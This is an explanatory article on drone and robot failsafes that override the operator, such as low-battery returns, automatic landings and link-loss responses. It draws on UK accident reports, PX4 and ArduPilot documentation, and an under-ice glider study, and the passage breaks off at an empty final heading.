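# Self-protective failsafes in drones and robots that override the operator

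## How a failsafe takes control from an operator

A failsafe is a preset routine that changes what a machine does when it detects a dangerous condition. A drone may fly home when its battery is low, block a command to steer into a wall, or cut power to an overheating motor. A factory robot may stop when somebody steps within its reach. Some of these routines override the operator's current command.

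In Derby, England, on 31 January 2024, a drone pilot began a high-priority search with 15 minutes of battery life left, which he believed was enough. About 12 minutes after take-off, an alarm signalled an automatic return. He cancelled the return, still expecting to finish. Shortly afterwards, the drone began to land by itself because its charge was too low. It was close to obstacles, and as he tried to fly it clear, it struck some small trees and fell. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2024) published this account without a full investigation, so it rests largely on what the pilot reported.

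The drone intervened twice. The pilot could decline the first intervention, an automatic return. During the second, an automatic landing, he tried only to steer, which is all a pilot can do at that stage with similar models, according to the manufacturer's manuals.

Return-to-home is automatic flight or travel back to a stored point, usually the place of take-off. Some makers call it return-to-launch or Return mode. An automatic landing is a descent that the machine starts itself, usually wherever it is, when its software calculates that it cannot get home. Both are takeovers, meaning changes of control between operator and machine in either direction.

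Here, "operator" means the person commanding the machine, which for a drone is the remote pilot. European law distinguishes the operator from the remote pilot. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), the operator of an unmanned aircraft can be a company. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives the example of a pilot who flies for a firm that sells drone services in its guidance page *What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?* The firm is then the legal operator, even though the pilot flies the drone.

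### From sensor reading to exit

Every failsafe follows the same sequence. A sensor takes a reading, and software uses it to estimate the quantity that matters, such as the flying time left. In a simple device, the estimate may just be the reading. The trigger is the measured condition that starts the failsafe, usually the estimate crossing a limit. The failsafe action is what the machine does next, such as issuing a warning, holding position, returning, landing or stopping its motors. An exit condition then determines when the action ends and who has control afterwards.

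A low-battery failsafe reads voltage and current and uses them to estimate either the state of charge, which is the percentage of the battery's capacity that remains, or the minutes of flight left. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the documentation for an open-source autopilot, describes a trigger that compares the flight time left with the time needed to return, including the descent and a safety margin. When the time left falls to the time needed, the drone enters Return mode, by default after hovering for a few seconds. It continues to return even if the estimate improves on the way.

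Link loss is the loss of the radio connection that carries commands to the machine or data back from it. The failsafe for it follows the same steps, but uses a timer instead of a battery gauge. The autopilot records when the last command arrived and treats the link as lost if no other command arrives within a set time.

Each step can fail while the others work. In July 2018 a DJI Matrice 210 RTK over a field in Aberdeenshire detected low voltage about five minutes into its flight and began an automatic landing. Seventeen seconds later, still 25 m up, it lost power and fell. The AAIB found that the drone's estimate of its state of charge had been far too high, and the voltage check caught the error too late to help. Voltage alone would not have been a good substitute for the estimate. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 210* (2019) explains that voltage does not fall in a straight line as a battery drains,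 so it is a poor guide to how much charge a safe return will take.

A trigger can also be set at the wrong level. At the Henley regatta in June 2022, a Freefly Alta X camera drone gave its low-voltage warning at a height of 50 m and lost controlled flight on the way back to its landing site. It fell onto a boat but injured nobody. The AAIB reported that the warning was set to come on at a lower voltage than recommended. The pilot could not recall checking the battery before take-off.

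A failsafe's response may be wrong even when the battery really is low. Near Kettering in October 2025, a pilot was already bringing a drone back at low level when the low-battery return started. The drone climbed automatically and hit overhead power lines before anyone cancelled the return, according to the AAIB (2026). Climbing first is sensible when a drone has to fly home over trees and roofs, but not when it is directly beneath a cable.

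Failsafes often keep control after the fault that triggered them has cleared. *Failsafe*, from the documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, states that after a radio or battery failsafe changes the drone's mode, the drone stays in that mode until the pilot changes it, even if the signal recovers. PX4 makes a partial exception for satellite positioning faults. If the fault clears during the opening hover, the drone resumes its mission, but once it has begun to return or land, it continues. One practical reason to keep the failsafe active is that an estimate fluctuating around its limit could otherwise repeatedly start and stop the return, leaving the pilot unsure who was in control.

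An operator can influence a failsafe at several points. The first is on the ground, when somebody chooses its limits and actions. The next is between the trigger and the action, when PX4 hovers to give the user time to notice what is happening and overrule it. After that, whether a command has any effect depends on the flight mode, the autopilot setting that determines which movements the pilot controls and which the machine controls. Many failsafes take over by changing the flight mode, and the operator takes control back by changing it again. This is why pushing the sticks during PX4's hover does not override the failsafe, while selecting another mode usually does.

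This arrangement can also surprise a pilot. In one AAIB case, a drone was making no progress towards home against a headwind, so the pilot selected Sport mode for more speed, as the emergency procedure prescribed. Changing modes cancelled the return, which did not re-engage when the pilot pressed the return button again.

### How much control the operator keeps

Failsafes differ a good deal in what they leave to the person at the controls. From most to least:

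1. The machine only warns. With PX4's battery action set to "Warning", the pilot gets a message and the drone keeps flying as commanded.
2. The operator can cancel the action beforehand. The Matrice 4 manual from the drone maker DJI (2025) describes a low-battery prompt with a countdown; the drone turns for home if the pilot confirms or does nothing.
3. The operator can cancel the action while it runs. An IF800 Tomcat starts its return at 15 per cent battery, and the pilot can then switch out of it, according to Inspired Flight Technologies' *Critically Low Battery*.
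4. The operator can only steer the action. During a Matrice 4's automatic landing the pilot can move the drone sideways and alter its rate of descent, but cannot call the landing off.
5. The operator cannot change the action at all. Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight by stopping the motors, sometimes with a parachute, and PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* offers no way to recover from it in the air.

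One aircraft usually carries several of these, and a single flight can move down the list as the battery drains, as the Derby flight did. The Matrice 4 manual describes the same progression. A pilot who cancels the return and flies on will get an automatic landing once the charge is only enough to descend from the current height. Cancelling the early intervention gives the pilot more time, but the later one leaves fewer choices. The Tomcat will not start its low-battery return again after the pilot has switched out of it.

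A pilot may have less control during a failsafe than the manual describes. In December 2022, a DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom that had started with a full battery was surveying a building site at Garstang, in Lancashire. The pilot received a critically low battery warning and the drone began to land. According to the manual, he could not cancel the landing but should have kept limited directional control. He said he had a little sideways control at first, but then the drone stopped responding. It came close to houses under construction, struck a site worker on the arm and fell to the ground. The worker was unhurt. AAIB's *DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom* (2023) did not establish a cause for the battery reading or the erratic flight.

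Control can also pass back and forth within seconds. In October 2024, a pilot near Lode, in Cambridgeshire, was landing a small drone when its critical-voltage landing routine began. The routine makes the drone climb to 15 m before landing it. According to the AAIB (2025), the pilot saw the drone rise without his command and cut all power to the motors, and it fell from about 6 m.

When an aircraft flies automatically, the EU regulation defines the remote pilot as the person who monitors it while "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". A pilot who can still steer during an automatic landing seems to meet this definition. Flight termination is much harder to reconcile with it, and so is what happened at Garstang after the control sticks stopped responding.

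### What the routine protects

A failsafe may protect people, the whole machine, one component of it, or the mission. One action often protects several of these. A drone that returns home on a low battery, for example, is intact, has hit nobody, and can fly again. Problems arise when protecting one puts another at risk.

The clearest examples of failsafes that protect people are in ground robots. A protective stop is one that the robot's safety system starts by itself, for example when a person comes too close. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes connecting a presence sensor to the controller to trigger such a stop. An emergency stop is one that a person starts with a dedicated control, and it takes precedence over other functions. In ABB's manual, a single human action starts an emergency stop and another deliberate action releases it, but the release only permits a restart and does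 not trigger one. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires both kinds of stop in every robot cell. A robot arm bolted to a floor can usually stop where it is, but a multicopter that stops its motors falls on whatever is below, so drones use a range of returns, hovers and landings instead of a single emergency stop.

Protecting a drone's battery can conflict with protecting the drone. Draining a lithium battery too far damages it, so the Matrice 4's battery stops discharging at a low charge level when the aircraft is idle. DJI leaves that protection off in flight, which makes sense because cutting power at 50 m would destroy the drone.

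Derating protects a component by reducing the power or speed the machine may use, which is gentler than switching the part off. The operator stays in control but can do less, so derating is hard to place among the degrees of control. It can still endanger the aircraft. DroneDJ (2022), a news site, reported on the AAIB's investigation of a crash involving a British police force's Matrice 210. One of the drone's two batteries disconnected shortly after take-off, and its maximum speed dropped automatically. The user manual did not mention this speed limit. The wind at 400 ft was stronger than forecast and beyond the drone's rated limit. The drone drifted out of sight, lost its link, began an automatic landing when the battery became critically low, and hit the wall of a house. The reduced speed probably made it harder for the drone to fly against the wind, though full speed might not have saved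 it either.

At Garstang, protecting the drone conflicted with protecting the people under it. An immediate landing is meant to bring a drone down under control before its battery dies, which also protects bystanders if the battery really is dying. Afterwards, the battery's own indicator showed 50 to 75 per cent charge. If that figure was right, the failsafe brought the drone down among site workers when its battery was not about to die.

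Other rules put the safety of third parties ahead of saving the drone. For two common classes of small drone, the European Commission requires an untethered aircraft that cannot recover a lost link to end its flight in a way that reduces the effect on third parties. The rule does not require the drone to survive. Flight termination has the same priority, but PX4's *Parachute* warns that even with a parachute, the vehicle may be destroyed or cause harm.

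Low-battery failsafes tend to put the battery ahead of the mission, and pilots tend to object. In December 2025, a drone searching for a missing person at night near Willington, County Durham, turned for home on a low battery. Its return was cancelled, and under manual control it then hit a power line that nobody had seen (AAIB, 2026). The accident does not prove that returning would have been safer, because the Kettering drone hit power lines while carrying out its failsafe. But the battery threshold does not factor in the missing person, and a pilot trying to find them has a strong reason to discount the warning.

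### A rule, with somebody's judgement in it

This behaviour usually preserves the machine, but it comes from a rule that engineers wrote, not from a learned or felt drive to survive. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes a simple rule of this kind. By default, the failsafe triggers when the voltage stays below 10.5 volts for more than ten seconds, and the user chooses the action from a numbered menu. Option 2 sends the drone home. Option 0 only sounds the buzzer, flashes the lights and displays a warning. Option 5 stops the motors, which ArduPilot calls dangerous and advises against in most cases, but the drone will carry out even this option if the user has selected it, although doing so destroys the aircraft.

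When a drone turns back against its pilot's wishes, the disagreement is between the pilot and the designer. The designer set the rule in advance for flights in general, with a good idea of how batteries behave but no knowledge of what this pilot would be looking for. The pilot knows the place and the task but may be wrong about the battery, as the pilot in Derby was. The designer is not always the manufacturer. ArduPilot and PX4 leave many of the limits to whoever sets up the aircraft, and the person who lowered the warning voltage on the Henley drone also changed its rule by doing so.

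## Setting the battery level for an automatic return or landing

A low-battery failsafe has to start while the drone can still get home, but not so early that it cuts the flight short needlessly. The simplest method is to choose a battery percentage in advance and use it on every flight. However, a fixed percentage doesn't account for how much charge the return will take, which depends on how far away the drone is, how high it has to climb first and how strong the headwind is.

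### Fixed levels

PX4 has three battery levels, in descending order: warn, failsafe and emergency. The pilot gets a message at the warn level regardless of the user's other settings, and a separate setting determines what happens at the other two levels. With PX4's recommended option, the drone returns at the failsafe level and lands where it is at the emergency level. A variant for aircraft with parachutes replaces that landing with flight termination, since a parachute still works when the battery is empty. PX4 also prevents the motors from starting on the ground if the charge is already below the failsafe level. In an older version, 1.15, this check was off by default.

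The American drone maker Skydio lists defaults of 15, 7 and 5 per cent for the three battery levels in its *Supported MAVLink Parameters*. All three settings are read-only, so an operator's software can display them but not change them.

ArduPilot's battery failsafe has two layers, and each can trigger on voltage, on remaining capacity, or on whichever limit the battery reaches first. The 10.5-volt default belongs to the first layer. For capacity, ArduPilot suggests 20 per cent of a full battery, entered in milliampere-hours (mAh), the usual unit of battery charge, so the limit for a 5,000 mAh pack would be 1,000 mAh. The second layer has lower limits and its own action. ArduPilot suggests returning at the first layer and landing at the second as a reasonable pairing. The second layer is optional, but without it, no further battery failsafe can trigger once the pilot has switched out of the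 first.

A voltage limit has to suit the battery. Drone batteries have cells in series, so the default limit of 10.5 V is 3.5 V per cell in a three-cell pack, which PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* gives as the practical minimum for a lithium-polymer cell in flight. In a four-cell pack, the same limit is only about 2.6 V per cell, below the 3.0 V that PX4 gives as the point of damage. If a builder fits a four-cell pack and keeps the default, the voltage trigger will act only after the battery is damaged, and quite possibly after the drone has come down.

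### Allowing for the distance home

PX4's recommended option adds a second trigger, the distance-aware return. It sends the drone home when

remaining flight time ≤ factor × estimated return time + margin

Aviators call this point "bingo fuel". The software calculates the remaining flight time by multiplying the battery's state of charge by its capacity and dividing by the average current. The average starts from a value the user enters, which should match the current the aircraft typically draws in flight. If the drone has several batteries, the software uses the shortest remaining time among them.

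The return time covers the whole journey, and PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)* describes its stages. A multicopter some way from home first climbs to its return height, 60 m by default. It then flies to the landing place, descends quickly to 30 m and lands more slowly from there. Close to home, it may not need to climb as far.

PX4's current documentation gives the formula in *RtlTimeEstimate (UORB message)*. PX4's *Parameter Reference* for version 1.14 lists defaults of 1.1 for the safety factor and 100 seconds for the safety margin. Both are adjustable and may differ in later versions, so it is safer to check the values on the aircraft before relying on them. The factor adds more time on longer trips, while the margin protects short trips, where an extra 10 per cent would be only a few seconds.

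Suppose a drone has a 5,000 mAh battery and draws a steady 20 A, so a full charge lasts 900 s. It is 1,800 m from home at a height of 60 m, and its user has set a return height of 100 m to clear some tall trees. It climbs at 3 m/s, flies home at 10 m/s and, for simplicity, descends at a constant 2 m/s. The climb takes 13 s, the crossing 180 s and the descent 50 s, for a total of about 243 s. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.1 gives 268 s, and adding the 100 s margin gives 368 s. The drone therefore has to turn back when 41 per cent of its charge is left.

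| Position and ground speed | Time needed | With factor and margin | Charge at which it turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m out, 10 m/s | 93 s | 203 s | 23% |
| 1,800 m out, 10 m/s | 243 s | 368 s | 41% |
| 1,800 m out, 5 m/s | 423 s | 566 s | 63% |

A fixed trigger at 20 per cent would leave this drone 180 s of power. From 1,800 m away, it would climb, cover about 1,670 m and run out of charge 130 m short of home, still 100 m up. With an emergency landing level of 5 per cent, the figure on Skydio's list, it would still run out of charge in the air. It would stop returning nearly 600 m from home and start a 50 s descent with 45 s of power left.

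In still air, a 20 per cent charge is enough to bring the drone back from about 1,170 m with nothing to spare. With the same factor and margin as before, that distance falls to less than 100 m. A fixed 20 per cent setting may therefore be sensible for inspecting a roof from the garden, but it is much too low for a search across open country.

Ground speed matters most in the example and is the hardest figure for a designer to know in advance. If the software expected 10 m/s and a headwind held the drone to 5 m/s, the drone would turn back with 368 s of flight left for a journey of 423 s. Its battery would run out just before it arrived overhead, with the whole descent still to come. The factor and margin together would cover ground speeds down to about 6 m/s. No battery level is high enough for a drone that makes no progress against the wind, as in the case where the pilot selected Sport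 mode.

Wingtra's help page *early rth due to low battery* describes a mapping drone that starts its return at a higher charge the farther it is from home. The drone's estimate of the charge it needs also accounts for the home point's height above sea level, because the motors need more power in thin air. Wingtra advises customers who find the return too early to move the home point closer to the area they are mapping. This is better than lowering the threshold because it shortens the return flight without reducing the safety margin.

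PX4 can also shorten the return journey by sending the drone to a rally point, an alternative landing place stored by the user. The user can choose a return type in which the drone flies home if the battery allows it and otherwise flies to the nearest rally point, provided that is closer than home. The failsafe then doesn't start until both home and the rally point are at the limit of the battery's range. This allows a longer flight, but the drone may no longer have enough charge to reach home with its full margin when the failsafe starts.

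### When the distance-aware return never starts

PX4's comparison needs a figure on each side. If either is missing, the trigger does not fire, and in the cases below the pilot gets no warning of that. PX4 lists them:

- The user has not entered the battery's capacity. The default value, −1, means "not set", so a battery that PX4 measures through its own power module has no flight-time estimate until somebody fills this in.
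- A battery connected through DroneCAN, a data network for drone components, sends only the basic battery message.
- A battery that reports over MAVLink, a message format that drones and ground stations share, leaves the field for remaining time empty.
- The drone has no valid home position or no valid estimate of its own global position.
- The user has chosen one of the two return types that can follow the planned mission's route (types 2 and 4), and a valid mission is loaded. PX4 does not estimate how long that route will take.

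The capacity setting is the most likely to mislead a builder. Someone who chooses the recommended option and sees three sensible percentages on the setup screen could reasonably believe that the drone will allow for distance, but it will do so only if the battery supplies its own estimate of remaining time.

Upgrading PX4 could also turn off the automatic distance-aware return without the owner realizing it. In version 1.15, this failsafe had its own setting, which defaulted to return. In the current version, it depends on the battery action setting. If the owner has chosen only warnings for a low battery, the drone now warns that a return is advisable and continues flying, whereas in version 1.15 it would have returned by default.

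When the distance-aware trigger is not working, the drone still has its fixed battery levels. A cautious user could disregard the other triggers and set the failsafe level high enough for the longest return the aircraft will ever make. In the example, that is 41 per cent, or 63 per cent if a strong headwind is likely. Close to home, where 23 per cent would be enough, this setting ends flights earlier than necessary. Most users would probably do better to check the capacity setting and keep the fixed level lower.

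### Estimating the charge

Both kinds of trigger are only as good as the estimated state of charge.

By default, PX4 estimates the remaining charge by comparing the measured voltage with the range between an empty battery and a full one. Load distorts this estimate because a battery's internal resistance lowers its voltage by the current multiplied by the resistance. A typical lithium-polymer cell has a resistance of 5 milliohms, according to PX4, so its voltage drops by 0.1 V at 20 A. On a scale from 3.5 V for empty to 4.05 V for full, the indicated charge would fall by 18 percentage points when the motors drew this current and recover when they stopped drawing it, although the battery had hardly drained.

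The other difficulty is the shape of the discharge curve, which plots voltage against remaining charge. *Battery Monitoring*, a guide from the chip maker Microchip, describes looking up the charge from the voltage as simple, but says it works poorly where the middle of the curve is flat. A small error in the voltage there becomes a large error in the charge.

PX4 can correct for load by adding back the voltage lost to internal resistance. It estimates that resistance continually because temperature and age change it. ArduPilot lets the user choose whether the battery failsafe responds to the raw or the corrected voltage. Users disagree over the choice in a forum thread, *BATT_FS_VOLTSRC Parameter Value*. One argues for the corrected voltage because the limit can then stay the same regardless of current or battery age. Another replies that the cells must not fall below their minimum voltage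 even under load, and that the corrected voltage can hide such a drop when resistance has risen. A participant had measured 170 milliohms across a three-cell pack in cool weather, which lowers the pack's output by 1.7 V for every 10 A drawn. The corrected voltage is a better guide to how much charge remains, while the raw voltage better shows whether the battery can power the motors at that moment.

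An alternative to relying on voltage alone is coulomb counting, in which the software continuously measures the current and adds it up over time. PX4's documentation describes this as very accurate for the energy consumed, but it can't determine how full the battery was at the start. PX4 therefore estimates the starting charge from the voltage, counts from there and blends the two estimates during the flight. It gives the voltage more weight as the battery empties, which limits the harm if the starting figure or the capacity was wrong.

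PX4 advises entering about 90 per cent of the capacity on the battery's label, because a figure that is too high can lead to a poor estimate or a sudden drop in it. In the worked example, this would reduce the drone's flight time from 900 s to 810 s, and it would turn back 90 s sooner.

Smart batteries track their own remaining charge. PX4's *Smart Batteries* describes their reports as more accurate than any estimate an autopilot can make for an ordinary battery. That may be true in general, but the next accident involved smart batteries.

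### A battery that showed 77 per cent at Tilbury

On 4 September 2018, an emergency-services crew was flying a DJI Matrice 210 over a cordoned-off area at Tilbury Docks, in Essex. The drone's two batteries were new, had the latest software and showed a full charge. Six and a half minutes after take-off, with the drone about 20 m up, the pilot saw a battery error on the controller and pressed the home button, but the drone appeared not to respond. A few seconds later its motors stopped, and it fell inside the cordon without hurting anyone.

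The recorded data, which the AAIB analysed separately from the manufacturer, show that the failsafe started an automatic landing only six seconds before the drone lost power at a height of 20 m. At the start of the flight, both batteries indicated 100 per cent charge, which normally corresponds to 26.3 V, but their voltage was 22.5 V. Nine seconds before the power loss, the voltage had fallen to about 18 V and the low-voltage check tripped, although the indicated charge was still 77 per cent. The automatic landing began three seconds later.

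DJI traced the false reading to the batteries' time in storage. An idle battery can generate a minute voltage, which the charge-counting software recorded as a small current flowing in. The AAIB calls this a "ghost" current. Over a long period in storage, the software added up this current, so the indicated charge rose while the real charge did not change. When somebody then charged the battery for use, charging stopped as soon as the indicated charge reached 100 per cent, leaving the battery partly charged but showing as full.

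The software already contained a correction for ghost currents, controlled by one bit in its settings. The battery manufacturer's default was off, which suits batteries of a different chemistry. DJI knew about the setting but kept the default because it expected the ghost current in these batteries to be small. In some of them the current was larger than expected but still within the design's tolerance, so an inspection for defective parts would have missed the problem.

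DJI's first repair, a battery update in August 2018, was meant to turn the correction on but did not fully work. The Tilbury batteries had this update. The update relied on an internal marker to confirm the installation, and DJI later found that some batteries had the software but never set the marker. A further update in November forced the correction on in every battery of the two affected types.

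Owners also had to update each pair of batteries separately by putting it in the aircraft. An owner with several pairs could easily have missed this because the user manual did not mention that the batteries had software. One of the two control apps could not display the battery's software version.

DJI also updated the flight controller, the computer that flies the drone. From November, it made its own estimate of the charge and compared it with the battery's at the points where a return or landing would be due. A difference of more than 10 per cent now triggers a return or an automatic landing. A December update improved the controller's estimate by having it count current. The cross-check addresses errors in the indicated charge, which no choice of threshold could have fixed. At Tilbury, a return level of 20, 30 or even 50 per cent would have made no difference, because the indicated charge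 never fell close to any of those levels.

The voltage check was supposed to catch such an error, but the AAIB found that its limit was too low to leave enough power for a return or a landing. A higher limit would have triggered the check sooner, but it would also have caused more false alarms when the motors drew a heavy current. Systems usually avoid false alarms by waiting to see whether a dip passes. ArduPilot waits ten seconds by default, but the flight at Tilbury ended only nine seconds after the low-voltage detection.

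In this case, a voltage check before take-off would have exposed the fault, because the battery indicated 100 per cent charge but measured nearly 4 V less than a full battery should. Voltage is a poor guide to charge in the middle of a flight, where the discharge curve is flat, but this does not matter when checking a battery that is supposed to be full.

The AAIB linked four Matrice 210 accidents between July and October 2018, including those at Tilbury and in Aberdeenshire, to falsely high battery readings. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority restricted operations with the affected batteries until owners had installed the corrected software. The opposite error had brought down a Matrice 210 in December 2017, when the system wrongly calculated that the charge was too low and cut power to the motors.

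### A landing at Worcester that nobody could explain

On 17 June 2018, a DJI Phantom 4 Pro took off in Worcester to survey a built-up area. Its battery showed 51 per cent and 13 minutes 17 seconds of flight remaining. According to the AAIB's *DJI Phantom 4* (2019), after a few uneventful minutes the flight mode on the controller changed from "gps" to "landing" without any action by the pilot. The drone stopped and hovered instead of landing.

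The pilot tried another flight mode, then return-to-home. He restarted the app and swapped the monitor for a different device, but the drone kept hovering. About six and a half minutes after take-off, when the display showed 11 per cent battery and 2 minutes 51 seconds remaining, the drone began to descend, hit the side of a building and fell 30 ft onto a flat roof.

DJI concluded that a critically low battery had caused the drone to land. The AAIB accepted this as a possible explanation for the final descent, since the manual puts the critical warning at about 10 per cent, but it does not explain the rest of the incident. The pilot said he had received no low-battery warning, and the display had shown "landing" for several minutes before the drone descended. Investigators could not establish the reason for that delay, or why the aircraft ignored the pilot's commands. A repair agency could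 say only that the aircraft had experienced an "unknown behaviour". DJI examined the aircraft without its battery, which the pilot later used several times in a new drone without trouble. DJI also said that the accident was unrelated to the fault in the Matrice batteries.

The published figures also show that the indicated charge fell by 40 points in about 390 seconds between take-off and the descent, or about one point every 10 seconds. However, the remaining flight times displayed at the start and end both correspond to 15 to 16 seconds per point. At the observed rate, the last 11 per cent would have lasted less than two minutes, not the 2 minutes 51 seconds displayed. The AAIB did not investigate the discrepancy, which may be due to a heavy current, a faulty charge reading or a display that used an average for the model. Whatever the cause, a return timed using the displayed flight times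 would have started too late.

### The drone that struck a worker near Preston

In the accident at Garstang, near Preston, on 5 December 2022, the indicated charge may instead have been too low. The battery's own indicator showed 50 to 75 per cent after the drone had landed itself and struck the site worker.

The owner had set this Mavic 2 Enterprise Zoom to give a low-battery alert at 30 per cent, which was meant to leave enough charge for a return, and a critical alert at 20 per cent. The pilot received only the critical alert, and the drone began landing at once. The manual provides for a ten-second delay at the critical level and an immediate landing if the charge is below 6 per cent. It also describes an automatic landing when the charge is only just enough to descend from the current height. For either of these landings to start, the software must have been using a very low battery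 reading.

The AAIB could not determine why. The battery had been through 43 of its rated 200 charging cycles. A repair facility found nothing wrong with it, and it appeared to have been properly seated in the aircraft. The flight log showed no loss of power or control. Investigators could not reconcile the charge shown on the battery's own indicator with the level shown on the pilot's controller, and the battery's indicator may have been the one that was wrong.

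This uncertainty makes it hard for a designer to choose a response. A sudden fall in the indicated charge may mean that the battery is failing, in which case landing immediately is safest, but it may equally be a bad reading, in which case an immediate landing needlessly brings the drone down among anyone below. A threshold triggers the same response either way. A second estimate, like the one DJI built into the Matrice, would reveal a disagreement, but the Matrice ends the flight whenever the estimates disagree, whichever is right. Ending the flight would have been correct at Tilbury, but it might have changed little at Garstang unless the drone had flown back to its starting point instead of landing where it was.

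The one early sign was a rapid drop in the indicated charge, from 95 to 88 per cent, while the pilot was checking the controls with the drone at about head height. He continued because 88 per cent was ample for the planned flight. The AAIB suggested that he might have considered that the abnormal drain was likely to continue, and aborted. With the drone still that low, he could have landed and changed the battery. A fixed battery level does not help with this decision, because the warning sign was the speed of the drop, and 88 per cent is far above any level at which a user would want a warning.

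## Choosing what the machine does when the control link fails

A pilot can usually cancel or steer a low-battery return but may be unable to do either after the control link fails. Whoever sets up the aircraft therefore has to decide before the flight what it will do if that happens. The best response depends on why the link failed and how long it will stay down, and the aircraft's software usually can't measure either.

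### Detecting the loss

Small drones often have two links. One carries the pilot's stick movements from a handheld transmitter. The other connects the autopilot to a ground station, typically a laptop or tablet running control software. PX4 gives each link its own failsafe, with a separate timeout and action, and lets the user turn either one off in particular flight modes. Separate failsafes are useful because a pilot who loses the ground station link may still have full control through the sticks.

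ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, a guide for fixed-wing aircraft, describes several signs of a lost transmitter signal. The receiver may stop delivering usable commands, or it may set a flag in its data to report the loss. Some very old receivers instead repeat the last roll, pitch and yaw commands and drop the throttle signal to its minimum. With these, the user has to set the transmitter's normal idle slightly above that minimum so that the autopilot can distinguish a pilot's idle command from a lost signal.

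ArduPilot monitors the link from the ground station by checking for a regular "heartbeat" message. The heartbeat can keep reaching the aircraft even when the ground station has stopped receiving the aircraft's signal, for example because of radio noise near the station. An optional setting detects this one-way failure by also checking the telemetry radio's report of how well the ground station's radio is receiving.

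One ArduPilot setting can hide a link loss from the autopilot. Some receivers output preset commands when they lose the transmitter, for example to open a parachute, and a user can tell ArduPilot to ignore the link-loss flag sent with them so that the commands take effect. The autopilot then treats the commands as valid and does not start its link-loss failsafe. ArduPilot's documentation warns that an aircraft landing far away on a low battery could drop out of radio range as it descends, and the receiver's preset flight mode would then cancel the landing and cause a crash.

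### How long to wait

Until the timeout expires, a PX4 drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received. If the pilot was commanding 12 m/s forward, the drone travels 6 m with nobody controlling it during a half-second timeout. During a five-second timeout it travels 60 m, which may be enough to reach a building. PX4 therefore advises keeping this timeout short.

A short timeout also reacts to brief dropouts, and a drone that turned for home whenever a tree blocked its signal would be almost unusable. To reduce this problem, PX4 usually hovers the drone before a failsafe action, then makes it return or land only if the transmitter has not reconnected by the end of the hover. The user can lengthen the hover for long-range flights, where the signal may be intermittent, or set its duration to zero.

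Waiting uses power, though. The drone in the earlier worked example, which can fly for 900 s on a full battery, would use nearly 7 per cent of a full charge in a one-minute hover. If it had lost the link by flying out of range, it would gain nothing from the wait.

Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so ArduPilot makes them circle by default, which may restore the signal by changing the aircraft's orientation. This is called the short failsafe. If the loss continues, a long failsafe sends the aircraft home. Only the short failsafe ends by itself when the signal returns, putting the aircraft back in its previous mode. If the pilot moved the mode switch during the outage, the aircraft enters the new mode as soon as the signal returns, even if its situation has changed since the pilot moved the switch.

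### What each response assumes

Holding position makes sense if the link is likely to recover by itself. Returning home makes sense if distance caused the loss, because flying back should restore the link. But returning requires a known home position, a clear path, enough power and enough speed to make progress against the wind. The police Matrice 210 that drifted out of contact may not have been fast enough.

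Landing demands less of the aircraft than returning home, but the aircraft may be over a road or a lake. If a multicopter has lost both manual control and a good position estimate, PX4 first tries to return, falls back to landing if it cannot navigate home, and just descends if it has no position estimate at all.

Continuing the mission makes sense only if the plan will remain safe without anyone watching. ArduPilot offers this option for aircraft on a programmed route, and it may suit a survey over empty farmland that ends with a landing. ArduPilot can also ignore the loss of the handheld transmitter when the ground station has the longer range, and rely on the heartbeat failsafe instead. Flight termination, at the other extreme, is justified only where the aircraft would be more dangerous flying on than falling.

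A failsafe can wrongly assume that the aircraft is flying. According to ArduPilot's guide, its ground-station failsafe could run the motor while the aircraft is on the ground. The software tries to check that the aircraft is flying, but the guide still recommends using a separate arming switch or removing the propeller during ground tests. A failsafe return can also interrupt a landing that was going well, though ArduPilot's short failsafe does not interrupt automatic landings.

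PX4 has an unusual option for people who fly several drones from one ground station. If manual control drops out while a pilot is flying by hand, the drone holds position as though the pilot had selected that mode, with no failsafe alarm. If the drone is already flying automatically, the loss has no effect. This behavior is reasonable where operators expect dropouts, but it would be a poor default for pilots who don't expect them.

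### Surfacing under ice

A standard response can be badly suited to a particular place, as underwater gliders show. These robots travel by changing their buoyancy, moving forward as they sink and rise. They have no radio contact while submerged, so they surface regularly to get a GPS fix and exchange messages. In an emergency, a glider can drop a weight and float up for retrieval.

*Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, Allsup and colleagues, 2026) explains that this emergency ascent is not feasible under ice. The standard software for the paper's Slocum gliders treats a glider as trapped by ice if it cannot climb, or if it surfaces and cannot communicate or get a GPS signal. The software then starts a series of recovery missions. However, this can prevent a glider from entering an ice-covered area at all. Being out of contact is normal on a deliberate mission under ice and should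 not trigger recovery missions.

Wang and colleagues added a second computer that can change the glider's instructions during the mission. The leak sensor reads about 2.5 V when the hull is dry, and a reading below 2 V normally triggers an abort. The researchers say an abort "should be prohibited" under ice. Their system instead moves the glider to shallower water, where the pressure on the hull is lower, and turns it towards open water. Every few dives, the glider climbs gently with its tail up so the GPS antenna reaches the surface first. If the glider finds no signal within a set time, it dives again.

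For low power, the new response is to turn back early. The computer then recalculates when to surface:

new surfacing time = planned surfacing time − 2 × (planned turning time − time of the low-power reading)

Suppose a glider is due to turn after 10 hours and surface after 20, but its power runs low after 6. Turning then saves four hours each way, so it should surface after 12 hours, in the same place as planned. If power runs low when the glider is already on its way out, the surfacing time stays the same.

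The glider also checks for ice before it climbs to test for GPS. It uses the temperature of the upper water, an upward-looking echo sounder, the ice edge predicted by its pilots and the time since the mission began. These checks can wrongly indicate ice for long periods, so the system requires fewer of them as the need to surface becomes more urgent, with a leak ranked as most urgent. The new depth controls stay off until the glider has completed its first shallow dive, so that it can surface immediately if the added computer has a problem.

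An abort command may have caused the loss of the robot submarine Autosub2, which became trapped under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, its beacon gave a precise location, but the team had no chance of recovering it. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely to have caused the loss. The inquiry could not establish which it was without the vehicle.

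### A frozen workstation and a Global Hawk

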